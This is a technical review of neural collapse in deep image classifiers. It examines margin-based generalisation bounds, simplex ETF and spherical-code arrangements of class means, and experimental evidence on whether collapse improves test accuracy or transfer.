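The class $\mathcal{F}$ now contains the score differences for all pairs of classes and all allowed settings of the weights. Gao and colleagues omit the factor of 4 from the capacity term, although the theorem they cite includes it. The omission changes the size of the bound but not the direction in which it moves.

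| Term | What it measures | Behaviour in the terminal phase |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity, $4\mathfrak{R}/\gamma$ | How well the score differences can fit random signs, relative to the margin | Falls as the margin grows |
| Log-log | The cost of choosing the threshold after training | Falls very slowly as the margin grows |
| Empirical, $\widehat{E}$ | The fraction of training examples of class $y$ whose margin over $y'$ is below the threshold | Already zero |
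| Confidence | The allowance for an unlucky training set | Constant |

The union bound makes the result looser than it needs to be. If dog and ship both outscore cat on a picture of a cat, the network makes one mistake, but the sum counts it twice. Each class also adds $C-1$ copies of the confidence term, one for each rival class, so the bound gets looser as the number of classes increases.

Corollary 4.5 covers balanced data, the usual setting for neural collapse, where $\pi_y = 1/C$ and $N_y = N/C$. Added up over all ordered pairs of different classes, the two terms that depend on the margins become

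$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{(y,\,y')}\left[\frac{4\,\mathfrak{R}_{N/C}(\mathcal{F})}{\gamma_{y,y'}} + \sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(\log_2(4K/\gamma_{y,y'}))}{N}}\,\right].$$

The capacity term adds up the reciprocals of the margins, so the narrowest margins contribute the most. The six margins in the toy problem are 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and their reciprocals sum to 2.78. Dividing by the number of classes, three, and multiplying by 4 gives a capacity term of about 3.7 times the complexity. The margin of 1 accounts for more than a third of the sum. Doubling that margin would lower the sum to 2.28, while doubling the margin of 5 would lower it only to 2.68. The positions of the class means partly determine which pairs of classes have narrow margins.

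### Why the bound falls after training error reaches zero

Before the terminal phase, training can lower the bound by correcting mistakes. Gao and colleagues reason that once the model classifies every training example correctly, the empirical term is zero and cannot improve. But as the margins continue to grow, the capacity and log-log terms continue to fall, so the guarantee on test error keeps getting stronger. They offer this as the explanation for the rise in test accuracy that Papyan and colleagues recorded. The April paper also uses it to explain the rise in robustness, while the October version of the remark mentions only accuracy. In the 1990s, researchers had used margin theory to give a similar explanation for boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers.

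Gao and colleagues also describe how the margins grow. At the start of the terminal phase, they write, the class means already roughly form a simplex ETF, but the features of each class are still scattered around their mean. The examples closest to the decision boundary keep the margins small, and further training moves those examples towards their class mean.

Consider three fully separated classes whose means and weight vectors all have length 1. At a class mean, the margin over each other class is 1.5. The difference between two weight vectors has length $\sqrt{3}$, so a feature at distance $r$ from its mean, in the worst direction, has a margin of $1.5 - \sqrt{3}\,r$. If the farthest features of every class lie at distance 0.5, the smallest margin is about 0.63. It rises to 1.33 if that distance shrinks to 0.1, and to 1.5 at full collapse. The capacity term falls by more than half, although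 the class means and weights do not change. This is the most favourable case for the argument, because growing weights cannot explain the larger margins.

The Multiclass Margin Bound applies to functions that take pictures as inputs, so it covers unseen pictures. It therefore also avoids the objection that the unconstrained features model has no rule for new pictures. Gao and colleagues use that model only to link loss to margin, and that step does not need such a rule.

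Every $1/\gamma_{y,y'}$ is at most $1/p$, where $p$ is the smallest pairwise margin, so for balanced classes the capacity term of the bound is at most $4(C-1)\,\mathfrak{R}_{N/C}(\mathcal{F})/p$. This limit falls as $p$ grows, provided that the complexity stays the same. The class $\mathcal{F}$ must therefore be fixed in advance and large enough to contain every network that training passes through, which raises the separate question of whether the margins grow faster than the weights. Gao and colleagues instead argue that all the pairwise margins keep increasing because none can be below the smallest one. This does not follow, since one margin can shrink from 6 to 5 while the smallest grows from 1 to 2, but the falling limit is enough for their purpose.

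The empirical term also needs a small repair. Gao and colleagues count an example as a failure if its margin is less than or equal to the threshold. For each pair of classes, at least one example has a margin exactly equal to the pairwise margin, and at full collapse every example does. If the thresholds are set equal to the pairwise margins in that case, the formula counts each example as a failure against every rival class, and the empirical term for ten classes jumps from 0 to 9.

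Evaluating the bound at 99% of each margin solves the problem, because the empirical term is zero again and the capacity term is only about 1% higher. The original theorem of Kakade and colleagues doesn't have this problem, because it counts only margins strictly below the threshold.

Because the threshold can be chosen freely, the bound also depends less on the smallest margin. Suppose a class has 5,000 training examples, one with a margin of 0.01 over a particular rival class and the rest with margins of at least 1. The capacity term for this pair of classes is 400 times the complexity at a threshold of 0.01, but raising the threshold to 1 reduces it to 4 times the complexity and adds only 0.0002 for the one example that falls short. If further training raises that example's margin to 1, the bound at the better threshold of 1 improves by only 0.0002.

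This situation is likely to be common at the start of the terminal phase, when the last few examples have only just crossed the boundary. The smallest margin is then close to zero even if nearly all the others are wide. Training has to widen the margins of most examples, not just the narrowest ones, to tighten the best version of the bound by much. Growth in the smallest margin can therefore overstate how much the guarantee has improved.

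A bigger gap in the argument is that the bound is only an upper limit on test error, so test error can rise while the bound falls. Accuracy dropped during the terminal phase in three of the 21 networks that Papyan and colleagues trained, including by 2.66 points for DenseNet on ImageNet. If the training loss of these networks also kept falling, their margins probably grew too, and the bound would have tightened while their test accuracy fell. To explain the improvement, the argument needs evidence that test error follows the bound.

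### What the margin measurements found

In the October paper's one experiment on margin growth, Gao and colleagues trained VGG11, ResNet32 and DenseNet121 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and recorded the training loss and the smallest margin during training. They report that the smallest margin kept increasing as the loss approached zero.

Each network trained for 200 epochs by stochastic gradient descent with weight decay. The learning rate started at 0.05 and dropped tenfold at epochs 120 and 160. To reach 100% training accuracy, Gao and colleagues removed all dropout layers (which randomly switch off parts of a network during training) and augmented the data only with random flips.

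Gao and colleagues also write that they used the same settings as in another of their experiments, in which they fixed the last layer as a simplex ETF. If the last layer was also fixed in the margin experiment, its weights could not have grown, and the increase in margin must have come entirely from the features. The features could have become longer, gathered more tightly around their class means, or both. They plotted the raw margin, which does not separate these possibilities.

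The experiment supports the first part of the argument in practical runs, where weight decay keeps the loss above zero and the theorem guarantees little. It is weak evidence for the explanation as a whole, because it compares the margin with the training loss rather than with test accuracy. The squeeze ties the smallest margin closely to the training loss, so the margin almost has to grow as the loss vanishes. Driving the training loss towards zero would also have increased the smallest margin of the Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels, yet that network did no better than chance on new pictures.

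A stronger test would measure margins and test accuracy in the same networks throughout the terminal phase and check whether the networks whose margins grow most also gain the most test accuracy. It should include networks whose test accuracy falls and track the whole distribution of margins.

Gao and colleagues also measured the margins of individual pairs of classes on CIFAR-10, at the point in the terminal phase where each network had its highest test accuracy. The margins differed widely from pair to pair in all three architectures. They would all be equal at full collapse to a simplex ETF, so the networks were still some way from full collapse when they were most accurate. This fits the view that any benefit comes before collapse is complete.

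One of their other findings does not fit the margin explanation. In the April paper, Gao and colleagues froze the last layer in several rotated versions of the same arrangement. Rotation does not change the angles or lengths, so the margins at full collapse stay the same, but the networks still differed in test accuracy. They consider margins the most effective tool for understanding neural collapse, but they write that margins fail to explain this result and suggest looking for the cause in the earlier layers.

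### Related results since 2023

*Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) extends work on the connection between margins and collapse to the case where there are more classes than feature dimensions. No simplex ETF exists once the classes outnumber the dimensions by more than one. Like the proof by Garrod and colleagues, the paper concerns the arrangement that training leads to. It does not establish whether this arrangement lowers test error.

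*Beyond Unconstrained Features* (2024) addresses test error directly, for a small network and two classes. The classes have centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ around them. For a neuron with weight vector $\beta$ that separates them, the error rate on new examples is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\langle \mu, \beta\rangle}{\sigma\,\|\beta\|}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The fraction is the margin at the class centre, divided by the length of the weight vector and by the noise. If it equals 1, the error rate is about 16%, and if it equals 2, about 2.3%.

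Unlike a generalisation bound, this formula gives the error itself, and in this setting a larger normalised margin means fewer mistakes. Multiplying $\beta$ by 10 doesn't change the error, because the length cancels. The error depends on the size of the margin relative to $\sigma$, the scatter of new examples, which can't always be inferred from the margins on the training set. The same work proves that when the noise is low and the data have enough dimensions, there exists a two-neuron classifier that both collapses and has a very low error rate, but training might find a different one.

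*Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) comes closer to a result about training. It analyses very wide networks in the mean-field regime, which treats the neurons as a continuous distribution. The first stage of training finds the best distribution of neurons for a fixed last layer, and the second continues from there by gradient flow. If the classes are well separated to begin with, this training leads to both approximate variability collapse and a small test error. The proof uses Rademacher complexity, as does the one by Gao and colleagues.

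The paper notes, citing Hui and colleagues, that collapse does not by itself imply a small test error. Its theorem relies heavily on the separation of the data. The test error in the theorem also goes to zero as the number of training examples increases, whereas the late improvement in image classifiers occurs when the training set stays the same and only the training time increases.

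## How the bound depends on the arrangement of the class means

The Multiclass Margin Bound falls as the pairwise margins grow. At full collapse, those margins depend only on the lengths of the class means and the angles between them. With many classes, even the best possible angles give margins barely wider than perpendicular class means do.

### Margins and angles at full collapse

At full collapse, every feature of class $y$ sits at its class mean, which coincides with the weight vector $w_y$. If all these vectors have length $\rho$, the margin of $y$ over $y'$ is

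$$\gamma_{y,y'} = \langle w_y - w_{y'},\, w_y\rangle = \rho^2 - \langle w_y, w_{y'}\rangle .$$

The margin between two classes is half the squared distance between their means. Perpendicular means of length $\rho$ have an inner product of zero, so every margin is $\rho^2$. If $C$ class means of the same length form a simplex ETF, the cosine between any two is $-1/(C-1)$, which raises every margin to $\rho^2\,C/(C-1)$.

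| Classes | Margin, perpendicular means | Margin, simplex ETF | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $\rho^2$ | $2\rho^2$ | 100% |
| 3 | $\rho^2$ | $1.5\rho^2$ | 50% |
| 10 | $\rho^2$ | $1.11\rho^2$ | 11% |
| 100 | $\rho^2$ | $1.01\rho^2$ | 1% |
| 1,000 | $\rho^2$ | $1.001\rho^2$ | 0.1% |

No arrangement of vectors of length $\rho$ has a larger minimum margin than the simplex ETF. The margins of all $C(C-1)$ ordered pairs sum to $C^2\rho^2 - \|\sum_c w_c\|^2$, so their average, and therefore the minimum margin, is at most $\rho^2\,C/(C-1)$. In a simplex ETF, every margin equals this limit. For balanced classes, the ETF also minimises the bound's capacity term, which sums the reciprocals of the margins. Compared with perpendicular means, the ETF lowers this term by 10% for ten classes and by 1% for 100.

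Nearly perpendicular means are easy to obtain because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. For ten random directions in 512 dimensions, a common size for features, the cosines are typically within about 0.04 of zero. The average margin is then about $\rho^2$ and the smallest about $0.9\rho^2$. According to *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022), perpendicular means are also the only global minimum of an unconstrained features model that uses squared error and adds no constants to the scores.

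Subtracting the global mean from $C$ perpendicular vectors of equal length gives a simplex ETF. The subtracted component makes up $1/C$ of each vector's squared length and does not help separate the classes, because they all share it. With 1,000 classes, it is only 0.1% of the squared length, so removing it shortens the vectors very little.

When there are many classes, changing the angles between class means can therefore add little to the margins in the terminal phase, unless the means start it bunched together. If the means for cat and dog had a cosine of 0.5, their margin would be only $0.5\rho^2$, and spreading them out would increase it greatly. But for a network on ImageNet whose class means are already perpendicular, completing the simplex ETF would widen the margins by 0.1%. Lengthening the features and weights by 0.05% each would increase the raw margins by the same amount.

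### The simplex ETF as a code against noise

Papyan and colleagues give a separate argument for the simplex ETF, taken from communication theory. A sender transmits one of $C$ codewords, which are vectors of length at most 1. The channel adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, and the receiver uses a linear classifier to guess which codeword was sent. The codewords represent the class means, and the noise represents the scatter of features around them.

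Papyan and colleagues look for the codewords that give the fewest errors as the noise vanishes. They measure success by the error exponent

$$\beta = -\lim_{\sigma \to 0} \sigma^2 \log \Pr(\text{error}),$$

so the error rate shrinks roughly like $e^{-\beta/\sigma^2}$. They prove that the best possible exponent is $C/(4(C-1))$ and that only simplex ETFs reach it.

The formula comes from the distance between codewords. An error occurs when noise moves the signal more than halfway to another codeword. For codewords at distance $D$, its probability shrinks like $e^{-D^2/(8\sigma^2)}$. In a simplex ETF of unit vectors, $D^2 = 2C/(C-1)$, which gives the exponent above. Perpendicular codewords have $D^2 = 2$ and an exponent of $1/4$.

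The ETF's advantage is again a factor of $C/(C-1)$, but here the factor is in the exponent. With ten classes and $\sigma = 0.2$, switching from perpendicular codewords to a simplex ETF cuts the error rate from about 0.17% to 0.08%. With 100 classes and the same noise, the rate falls only from about 1.2% to 1.1%.

The theorem concerns the error rate itself, whereas a margin bound only gives an upper limit on it. However, the theorem assumes Gaussian noise that is equally strong in all directions and vanishingly small. A margin bound makes no such assumption, but it needs a capacity term to account for the choice of network. The coding argument has no training set, because a designer picks the class means. Papyan and colleagues justify the vanishing noise by variability collapse, which they measured on training examples, but test error depends on the scatter of new examples.

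### More classes than the dimensions allow

When the number of feature dimensions $d$ is too small for a simplex ETF (below $C-1$), Gao and colleagues propose in their April paper that the class means form a Grassmannian frame. They define this as a set of unit vectors whose largest absolute inner product is as small as possible. The Welch bound limits how small it can be:

$$\max_{y \ne y'} |\langle w_y, w_{y'}\rangle| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{C-d}{d\,(C-1)}} .$$

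When $d = C-1$, the right side is $1/(C-1)$, which a simplex ETF attains. Equality is possible only if $C \le d(d+1)/2$.

The absolute value in this definition of a Grassmannian frame is a mistake when the goal is to widen margins, because two opposite vectors have the widest possible margin, $2\rho^2$, but also the largest possible absolute inner product. For four classes in a plane, a cross gives a smallest margin of $\rho^2$, while a Grassmannian frame places four lines 45 degrees apart and gives a smallest margin of only $0.29\rho^2$. Gao and colleagues use the cross as their example, and their proofs minimise the signed inner product. The arrangement they need is a spherical code, which places points on a sphere so that the closest two are as far apart as possible.

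The best smallest margin then depends on how the number of classes compares with the dimension:

| Number of classes | Best smallest margin |
|---|---|
| Up to $d+1$ | $\rho^2\,C/(C-1)$ |
| $d+2$ to $2d$ | $\rho^2$ |
| More than $2d$ | Below $\rho^2$, with no general formula |

The middle row follows from Rankin's theorem that among $d+2$ or more vectors, at least two must form an angle of 90 degrees or less. With up to $2d$ classes, all angles between the class means can be 90 degrees or more, for example if the means point in both directions along each of $d$ perpendicular axes.

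Jiang and colleagues describe the general case with softmax codes, in which each class mean lies as far as possible from the convex hull of the others (the set of all their weighted averages). Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026), in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, proved that softmax codes and spherical codes are the same for $d+2$ to $2d$ classes. They also found that there can be more than one best arrangement in this range. For example, six classes in four dimensions can form either a tetrahedron plus two opposite vectors or two triangles in perpendicular planes, both with a smallest margin of $\rho^2$.

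The capacity term is also the same for both arrangements. The tetrahedron with its extra pair has 12 ordered pairs with a margin of $\tfrac43\rho^2$, two with $2\rho^2$ and 16 with $\rho^2$. The two triangles have 12 with $1.5\rho^2$ and 18 with $\rho^2$. In both cases the reciprocals of the margins add up to $26/\rho^2$. However, Alcala and colleagues show that, among softmax codes, the cross-entropy loss is lowest for the tetrahedron with its extra pair when the scores are large enough, and for the two triangles when they are small enough.

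The angles between class means matter much more when there are very few dimensions. In a plane, the best arrangement spaces the means evenly around a circle, and with ten classes the smallest margin is $0.19\rho^2$, about a sixth of its value in nine dimensions. A modest number of dimensions avoids this, since Jiang and colleagues show that the dimension needed for a given separation grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes.

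In another experiment, with ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, test accuracy and the best achievable separation both fell as the feature dimension shrank. This is consistent with the margin explanation, but reducing the dimension can also make the training set harder to fit, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the angles.

Ordinary networks may not reach these ideal arrangements. Jiang and colleagues fixed the lengths of the features and weights. They report that training with weight decay instead does not produce equal lengths and even spacing when there are many classes.

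### Unequal class sizes

Neural collapse also changes when some classes have far more training examples than others. Fang and colleagues (2021) found that with extreme imbalance, the vectors of the small classes become parallel, an effect they called minority collapse. The margins between those classes then shrink towards zero.

Gao and colleagues apply their bound to this case in Corollary 3.12. Suppose $C_1$ large classes have $N_1$ examples each, the other classes have $N_2$ each, and $R = N_1/N_2$. If test pictures follow the same proportions, each small class makes up a share of

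$$\frac{1}{C_1 R + C - C_1}$$

of all pictures, and the bound multiplies the terms for its margins by this share. With five large and five small classes and $R = 100$, the share is about 0.2%.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the margins between small classes must approach zero as $R$ grows if the bound stays constant, but the bound need not stay constant. Because these classes make up a small share of the data, narrow margins between them raise the bound only slightly. That doesn't cause the margins to narrow, so the cause must come from the training process.

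They also leave out how complexity depends on sample size. If complexity falls with the square root of the number of examples, as it does for linear classifiers on fixed features, a class with a hundredth of the examples has ten times the complexity. A margin between two small classes then counts a tenth as much as an equal margin between two large ones, rather than a hundredth. On a test set with equal numbers from every class, it would count ten times as much. The bound is therefore a strong indicator of minority collapse only if errors on small classes matter as much as errors on large ones.

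### Permuted and rotated classifiers

After collapse, the class means of two networks can form the same shape but differ in which class sits at which corner (a permutation) or in how the whole shape is turned (a rotation). Gao and colleagues tested whether these differences affect accuracy by fixing the last layer before training, so that the features had to line up with it. For each combination of network and dataset, they trained ten times with different permutations and ten times with different rotations, all with the same random seed.

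In the April paper, the features had six dimensions for CIFAR-10 and 64 for CIFAR-100, too few for a simplex ETF. The networks reached about 100% training accuracy in every setting. The table gives the gap in test accuracy between the best and worst of the ten runs, in percentage points.

| Change | Dataset | VGG11 | ResNet34 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
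| Permutation | CIFAR-100 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 0.84 |
| Rotation | CIFAR-10 | 1.07 | 1.73 | 0.63 |
| Rotation | CIFAR-100 | 1.52 | 1.16 | 1.59 |

These gaps are as large as many of the late improvements that margins are supposed to explain. The October paper repeats the experiment with enough feature dimensions to fit a simplex ETF and again reports differences in test accuracy.

The margin bound cannot explain an effect of rotation, as Gao and colleagues concede. If $Q$ is a rotation, then $\langle Qw_y - Qw_{y'},\, Qh\rangle = \langle w_y - w_{y'},\, h\rangle$, so every margin and every term of the bound stay the same. In the October paper, they suggest that rotation might matter because it changes how many entries of a feature vector are close to zero.

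Permuting the classes does not change the bound at full collapse either. With balanced classes, a permutation only reorders the terms in the sum. Permuting the corners of a simplex ETF amounts to rotating or reflecting it, so all the margins stay equal. Gao and colleagues reply that real networks never collapse completely, which leaves the margins unequal. That is true, but it does not show that a permutation would make the bound better or worse.

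### Ordinary variation between runs

Retraining a network with a different random seed also changes its test accuracy. In *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), Picard trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 500 seeds and found that accuracies around 90.5% were as common as those around 91.0%. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports an average accuracy of 94.42% on the same dataset, with some seeds above 95% and some pairs of runs more than a percentage point apart. According to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), Picard also tested 50 seeds on ImageNet and found a standard deviation of 0.1 points and a gap of 0.5 points between the best and worst.

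The permutation gaps on CIFAR-10, between 0.49 and 0.71 points, are therefore about as large as different seeds would produce. The rotation gaps for VGG11 and ResNet34 look larger than ten runs would usually produce. However, networks with six feature dimensions may vary more between seeds than standard ones, and the CIFAR-100 networks need a separate comparison.

Using one seed throughout does not remove this variation, because calculations on graphics processors are not exactly repeatable and tiny differences can grow during training. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020), the standard deviation of accuracy across 50 runs with the same seed was 74% of that across different seeds. Gao and colleagues needed a control group of ten runs with an identical last layer, but their results tables do not include one.

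There is a further reason to read the rotation results as ordinary variation. Gao and colleagues added a trainable linear layer just before the features, to set their dimension. Let $A$ be that layer's weight matrix and $b(x)$ its input. The score for class $c$ after a rotation $Q$ is

$$\langle Qw_c,\, A\,b(x)\rangle = \langle w_c,\, Q^\top\! A\,b(x)\rangle .$$

If nothing nonlinear comes between the fixed classifier and the layer before it, rotating the classifier thus has the same effect as leaving it unrotated and starting the earlier layer from $Q^\top A$ instead of $A$. This changes that layer's starting weights, much as a new seed would. Stochastic gradient descent preserves the equivalence at every step, even with momentum and weight decay.

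Permutations could have a real effect when the angles are unequal, because they change which classes are neighbours. But rotation produced the larger gap in five of the six combinations of network and dataset. This suggests much of the spread in both experiments is ordinary variation.

Jiang and colleagues provide better evidence that it matters which class is assigned to which position. They trained a ResNet18 with two feature dimensions on four CIFAR-10 classes (cars, trucks, cats and dogs). The best arrangement is a cross, and there are three ways to assign the classes to it. Test accuracy was 91.90% and 92.13% for the two assignments with cat next to dog, and 89.95% for the one with cat opposite dog. With 4,000 test pictures, a gap of about two points is roughly three times the standard deviation that independent errors on individual pictures could produce. When the last layer was also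 trained, cat and dog ended up next to each other in all five trials.

This result fits poorly with the margin explanation, because test accuracy was lowest for the assignment that gave the widest margin to the two animals, which look alike. At full collapse, opposite classes have a margin of $2\rho^2$ and neighbours a margin of $\rho^2$. The sum in the bound is the same for all three assignments. Jiang and colleagues interpret the result as a benefit of placing similar classes close together, and Gao and colleagues offer the same intuition for their permutations.

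### Theorem 4.8: covering the pictures with balls

To explain the effect of permutations, Gao and colleagues derive another guarantee that depends on how varied the pictures in each class are. They assume that the network is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning that moving a picture by some distance moves its feature by at most $L$ times that distance.

Suppose a new picture of class $y$ lies within distance $\epsilon$ of a training picture of the same class. Its feature then lies within $L\epsilon$ of the training feature, and the score gap between $y$ and $y'$ differs by at most $L\epsilon\,\|w_y - w_{y'}\|$. The training picture has a gap of at least $\gamma_{y,y'}$, so the new picture also gets the right label if

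$$\epsilon < \epsilon_{y,y'} = \frac{\gamma_{y,y'}}{L\,\|w_y - w_{y'}\|}$$

for every rival class $y'$.

It remains to bound the chance that a new picture has no training picture that close. This depends on the covering number $\mathcal{N}(\epsilon, \mathcal{M}_y)$, the smallest number of balls of radius $\epsilon$ that cover the set $\mathcal{M}_y$ of possible pictures of class $y$. If a class has at least as many training pictures as balls, Theorem 4.8 gives

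$$\text{test accuracy} \;>\; 1 - \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{y} \max_{y' \neq y} \mathcal{N}(\epsilon_{y,y'}, \mathcal{M}_y).$$

Wider margins allow larger balls, so fewer are needed to cover a class. A class with more varied pictures needs more balls of the same size, so it could matter which class gets which margin. If halving the radius multiplies the number of balls by 4 for one class and by 16 for another, it is better to give the narrower margin to the first class.

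The main obstacle is the number of training pictures required. If covering a class needs ten balls along each independent direction in which its pictures vary, three directions need 1,000 balls and four need 10,000. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures per class, which would be enough for only three directions, although each picture consists of 3,072 numbers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem applies only to low-dimensional data.

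The theorem also doesn't explain the permutation experiments at full collapse, because only the closest rival of each class affects the guarantee. Alcala and colleagues' results imply that for $d+2$ to $2d$ classes, every class in an optimal arrangement has at least one rival at exactly 90 degrees. The April experiments, with ten classes in six dimensions and 100 classes in 64, both fall in this range. Every class then has the same radius, $\rho/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$, regardless of its position, so a permutation doesn't change the guarantee. The same holds for the cross with cars, trucks, cats and dogs.

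### Theorem 4.10: a guarantee below zero

Gao and colleagues offer Theorem 4.10 as an improvement that avoids the covering numbers. Let $n = N/C$ be the number of training examples per class, $\rho_y$ the greatest length of a feature in class $y$, and $g_y$ the geometric margin, the smallest value of $\gamma_{y,y'}/\|w_y - w_{y'}\|$ over the rivals of $y$. The theorem states that

$$\text{test accuracy} \ge 1 - \frac{2d}{C}\sum_y \left[\exp\!\Big(\frac{-n}{8d^2\rho_y^2}\Big) + \exp\!\Big(\frac{-n\,(g_y - \sqrt{n})^2}{8d^2\rho_y^2}\Big)\right].$$

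The proof splits the distance between a new feature and the average training feature of its class into the distance from the new feature to the true class mean and the distance from that mean to the training average. The new picture gets the right label if these two distances sum to less than $g_y$. Gao and colleagues set limits of $\sqrt{n}$ for the first distance and $g_y - \sqrt{n}$ for the second, then bound the chance that either exceeds its limit.

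This only works if $g_y$ is greater than $\sqrt{n}$, since a distance cannot stay below a negative number. For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 71. The paper does not check what this requirement does to the guarantee, but the calculation is short. A score gap is at most $\|w_y - w_{y'}\|$ times the length of the feature, so $g_y$ cannot exceed $\rho_y$. The proof therefore needs features longer than $\sqrt{n}$, which means that $n/\rho_y^2$ is less than 1. The first exponential alone then reduces the guaranteed accuracy to less than

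$$1 - 2d\,e^{-1/(8d^2)} .$$

The theorem's lower bound on accuracy is about −0.76 with one feature dimension and about −11 with six, and it keeps falling as dimensions are added. The bound is negative whenever the proof is valid, so it gives no information about accuracy, which can't be below zero.

With shorter features, the formula can give a high value, but the proof no longer supports it. For features of length 1 in six dimensions and 5,000 examples per class, the formula puts accuracy above 99.9999%, almost regardless of the margin. A network that has memorised random labels is a counterexample. It does no better than chance on new pictures, but if its scores have no added constants, shrinking all its features by the same factor can bring the formula's value as close to 100% as desired without changing any of its answers.

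The proof also treats the training features as independent draws from a fixed distribution, although the network that computes them was trained on the same examples. The Multiclass Margin Bound avoids this error because it holds for every network in the class at once.

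## The case that neural collapse concerns the training data only

Hui and colleagues regard neural collapse as mainly a result of optimisation that may have limited relevance to generalisation. They were responding to Papyan and colleagues, who had proposed that collapse improves generalisation and robustness. Hui and colleagues attribute much of the confusion to loose definitions. Researchers often did not say whether they meant collapse on the training set or on new data, and they ignored the number of training examples.

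### Train collapse and two kinds of test collapse

Hui and colleagues consider only variability collapse (NC1), because the other three tendencies mean little without it. Let $h_S^t(x)$ be the feature of picture $x$ after $t$ steps of training on the set $S$. They define three properties:

- Train collapse: there are distinct points $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_C$ such that $h_S^t(x_i) \to \mu_{y_i}$ as $t \to \infty$, for every training example $x_i$ with label $y_i$.
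- Weak test collapse: for every number of training examples $n$, the feature of a new picture converges to one of $C$ distinct points, with probability 1. It does not have to be the right one.
- Strong test collapse: for every $n$, the feature of a new picture converges to the point of its most probable class, with probability 1.

Strong test collapse cannot hold at every sample size. If it did, a network trained on ten pictures drawn at random from ten equally common classes would send practically every future picture to the correct point, and one could extract the best possible classifier from it. But the chance that ten pictures include all ten classes is only about 0.04%. Otherwise, the training set contains no examples of at least one class.

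Weak test collapse can be constructed. After ordinary training, an engineer could add layers that replace each feature with a code for the predicted class. The features of new pictures would then occupy exactly $C$ points, and accuracy would not change. Hui and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this, since it would have to map a continuous range of pictures to a few points.

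Neither train collapse nor weak test collapse guarantees good generalisation. A network could look up each training picture in a table and return its class mean, but return a random class mean for any other picture. Its training features would be fully collapsed, but with ten classes its test accuracy would be 10%. Han and colleagues describe a network that does even worse, sending every test picture to the wrong class mean.

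Good generalisation does not require collapse either. Hui and colleagues point to networks trained for less than one epoch on a very large dataset, so that no picture is used twice. Such a network doesn't fit its training set, but it can be as accurate as one that does.

These examples show only that collapse is possible without good test accuracy. Stochastic gradient descent on real labels does not normally produce a lookup table, so experiments are needed to determine how collapse and test accuracy are related in practice.

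### Spread on training and test pictures

Hui and colleagues measured collapse in real networks by dividing the average squared distance between features and their class means by the average squared distance between class means and the global mean. They computed this ratio for the training images and for the test images, using the test images' own class means for the latter. For weak test collapse, they replaced the class means with cluster centres that an algorithm found without labels.

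They trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five image datasets for 80,000 steps, with no data augmentation. Training error reached zero and training loss fell close to zero. In most of these runs, the spread on training images also fell towards zero, but the spread on test images did not become negligible in any run. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the weak measure of test spread was lower than the strong one, but it also levelled off above zero.

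Hui and colleagues accept that some networks did not fully collapse on their training sets either, and that finite training runs can only approximate the paper's definitions of collapse.

The results are good evidence against test collapse under the definition used, but weaker evidence against a link between collapse and the late rise in accuracy. The typical gain was a fraction of a percentage point, which would require only a small reduction in test spread, not its disappearance.

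### Larger training sets

In another experiment, Hui and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on between 12,500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and stopped each run when the training loss reached one millionth. Training on more images led to less spread on test data but more on training data. A VGG network trained on subsets of FashionMNIST showed the same pattern. The networks that generalised better had therefore collapsed less on their training sets.

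Hui and colleagues note that the differences in training spread may only reflect how far each run had progressed, since they would expect the spread to reach zero for every sample size with unlimited training time. They also warn against reading the lower test spread as a cause of better accuracy. Widely scattered test features would produce unreliable decisions, so any network with a lower test error will tend to have less test spread.

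The experiment also changes the amount of training data, whereas the rise in test accuracy after training error reaches zero happens with a fixed training set. The additional images are enough to explain the experiment's higher accuracy, regardless of any change in neural collapse.

The result also doesn't contradict margin bounds. All the runs stopped at the same loss, so their typical margins were probably similar. For example, in a ten-class problem, an example with a loss of one millionth has a smallest score gap between 13.8 and 16.0. But even if the margins were equal, a margin bound would correctly favour the larger training set, because the capacity term usually shrinks as the number of examples grows.

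### Transfer to other tasks

Hui and colleagues also argue that collapse can make features less useful for new tasks. Suppose a network learns to sort ten kinds of picture into two groups of five, and its features collapse to two points even on new pictures. A second classifier that uses only these features cannot distinguish the five kinds within a group. At best, it can predict one kind for each group and be right 20% of the time.

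Hui and colleagues trained one network to separate odd from even digits, and another to separate four kinds of vehicle from four kinds of animal in CIFAR-10. They saved copies of each network during training, then retrained each copy to recognise the individual digits or objects. The copies with more collapse on the training data reached lower accuracy on the new task.

This evidence has weaknesses. Copies with more collapse had usually trained for longer, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of collapse from other effects of long training. The digit experiment used only 100 test pictures, so each picture was worth one percentage point of accuracy. Hui and colleagues reported the best test accuracy across a range of learning rates, which favours lucky results.

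In a preliminary experiment, a network's last hidden layer collapsed first and most strongly, with earlier layers collapsing later and less. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, used such differences between layers in a larger test. They trained three networks on 100 ImageNet classes. Each had an encoder trained to resist collapse, followed by a two-layer projector whose weights they fixed as simplex ETFs to encourage collapse. They then trained new classifiers on the features from each part to recognise the classes in eight other datasets.

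| Network | Features from | NC1 (lower means more collapse) | Error on original classes (%) | Average error on new datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Encoder | 2.175 | 15.52 | 41.85 |
| VGG17 | Projector | 0.393 | 12.62 | 66.36 |
| ResNet18 | Encoder | 1.762 | 20.14 | 47.72 |
| ResNet18 | Projector | 0.341 | 16.14 | 63.08 |
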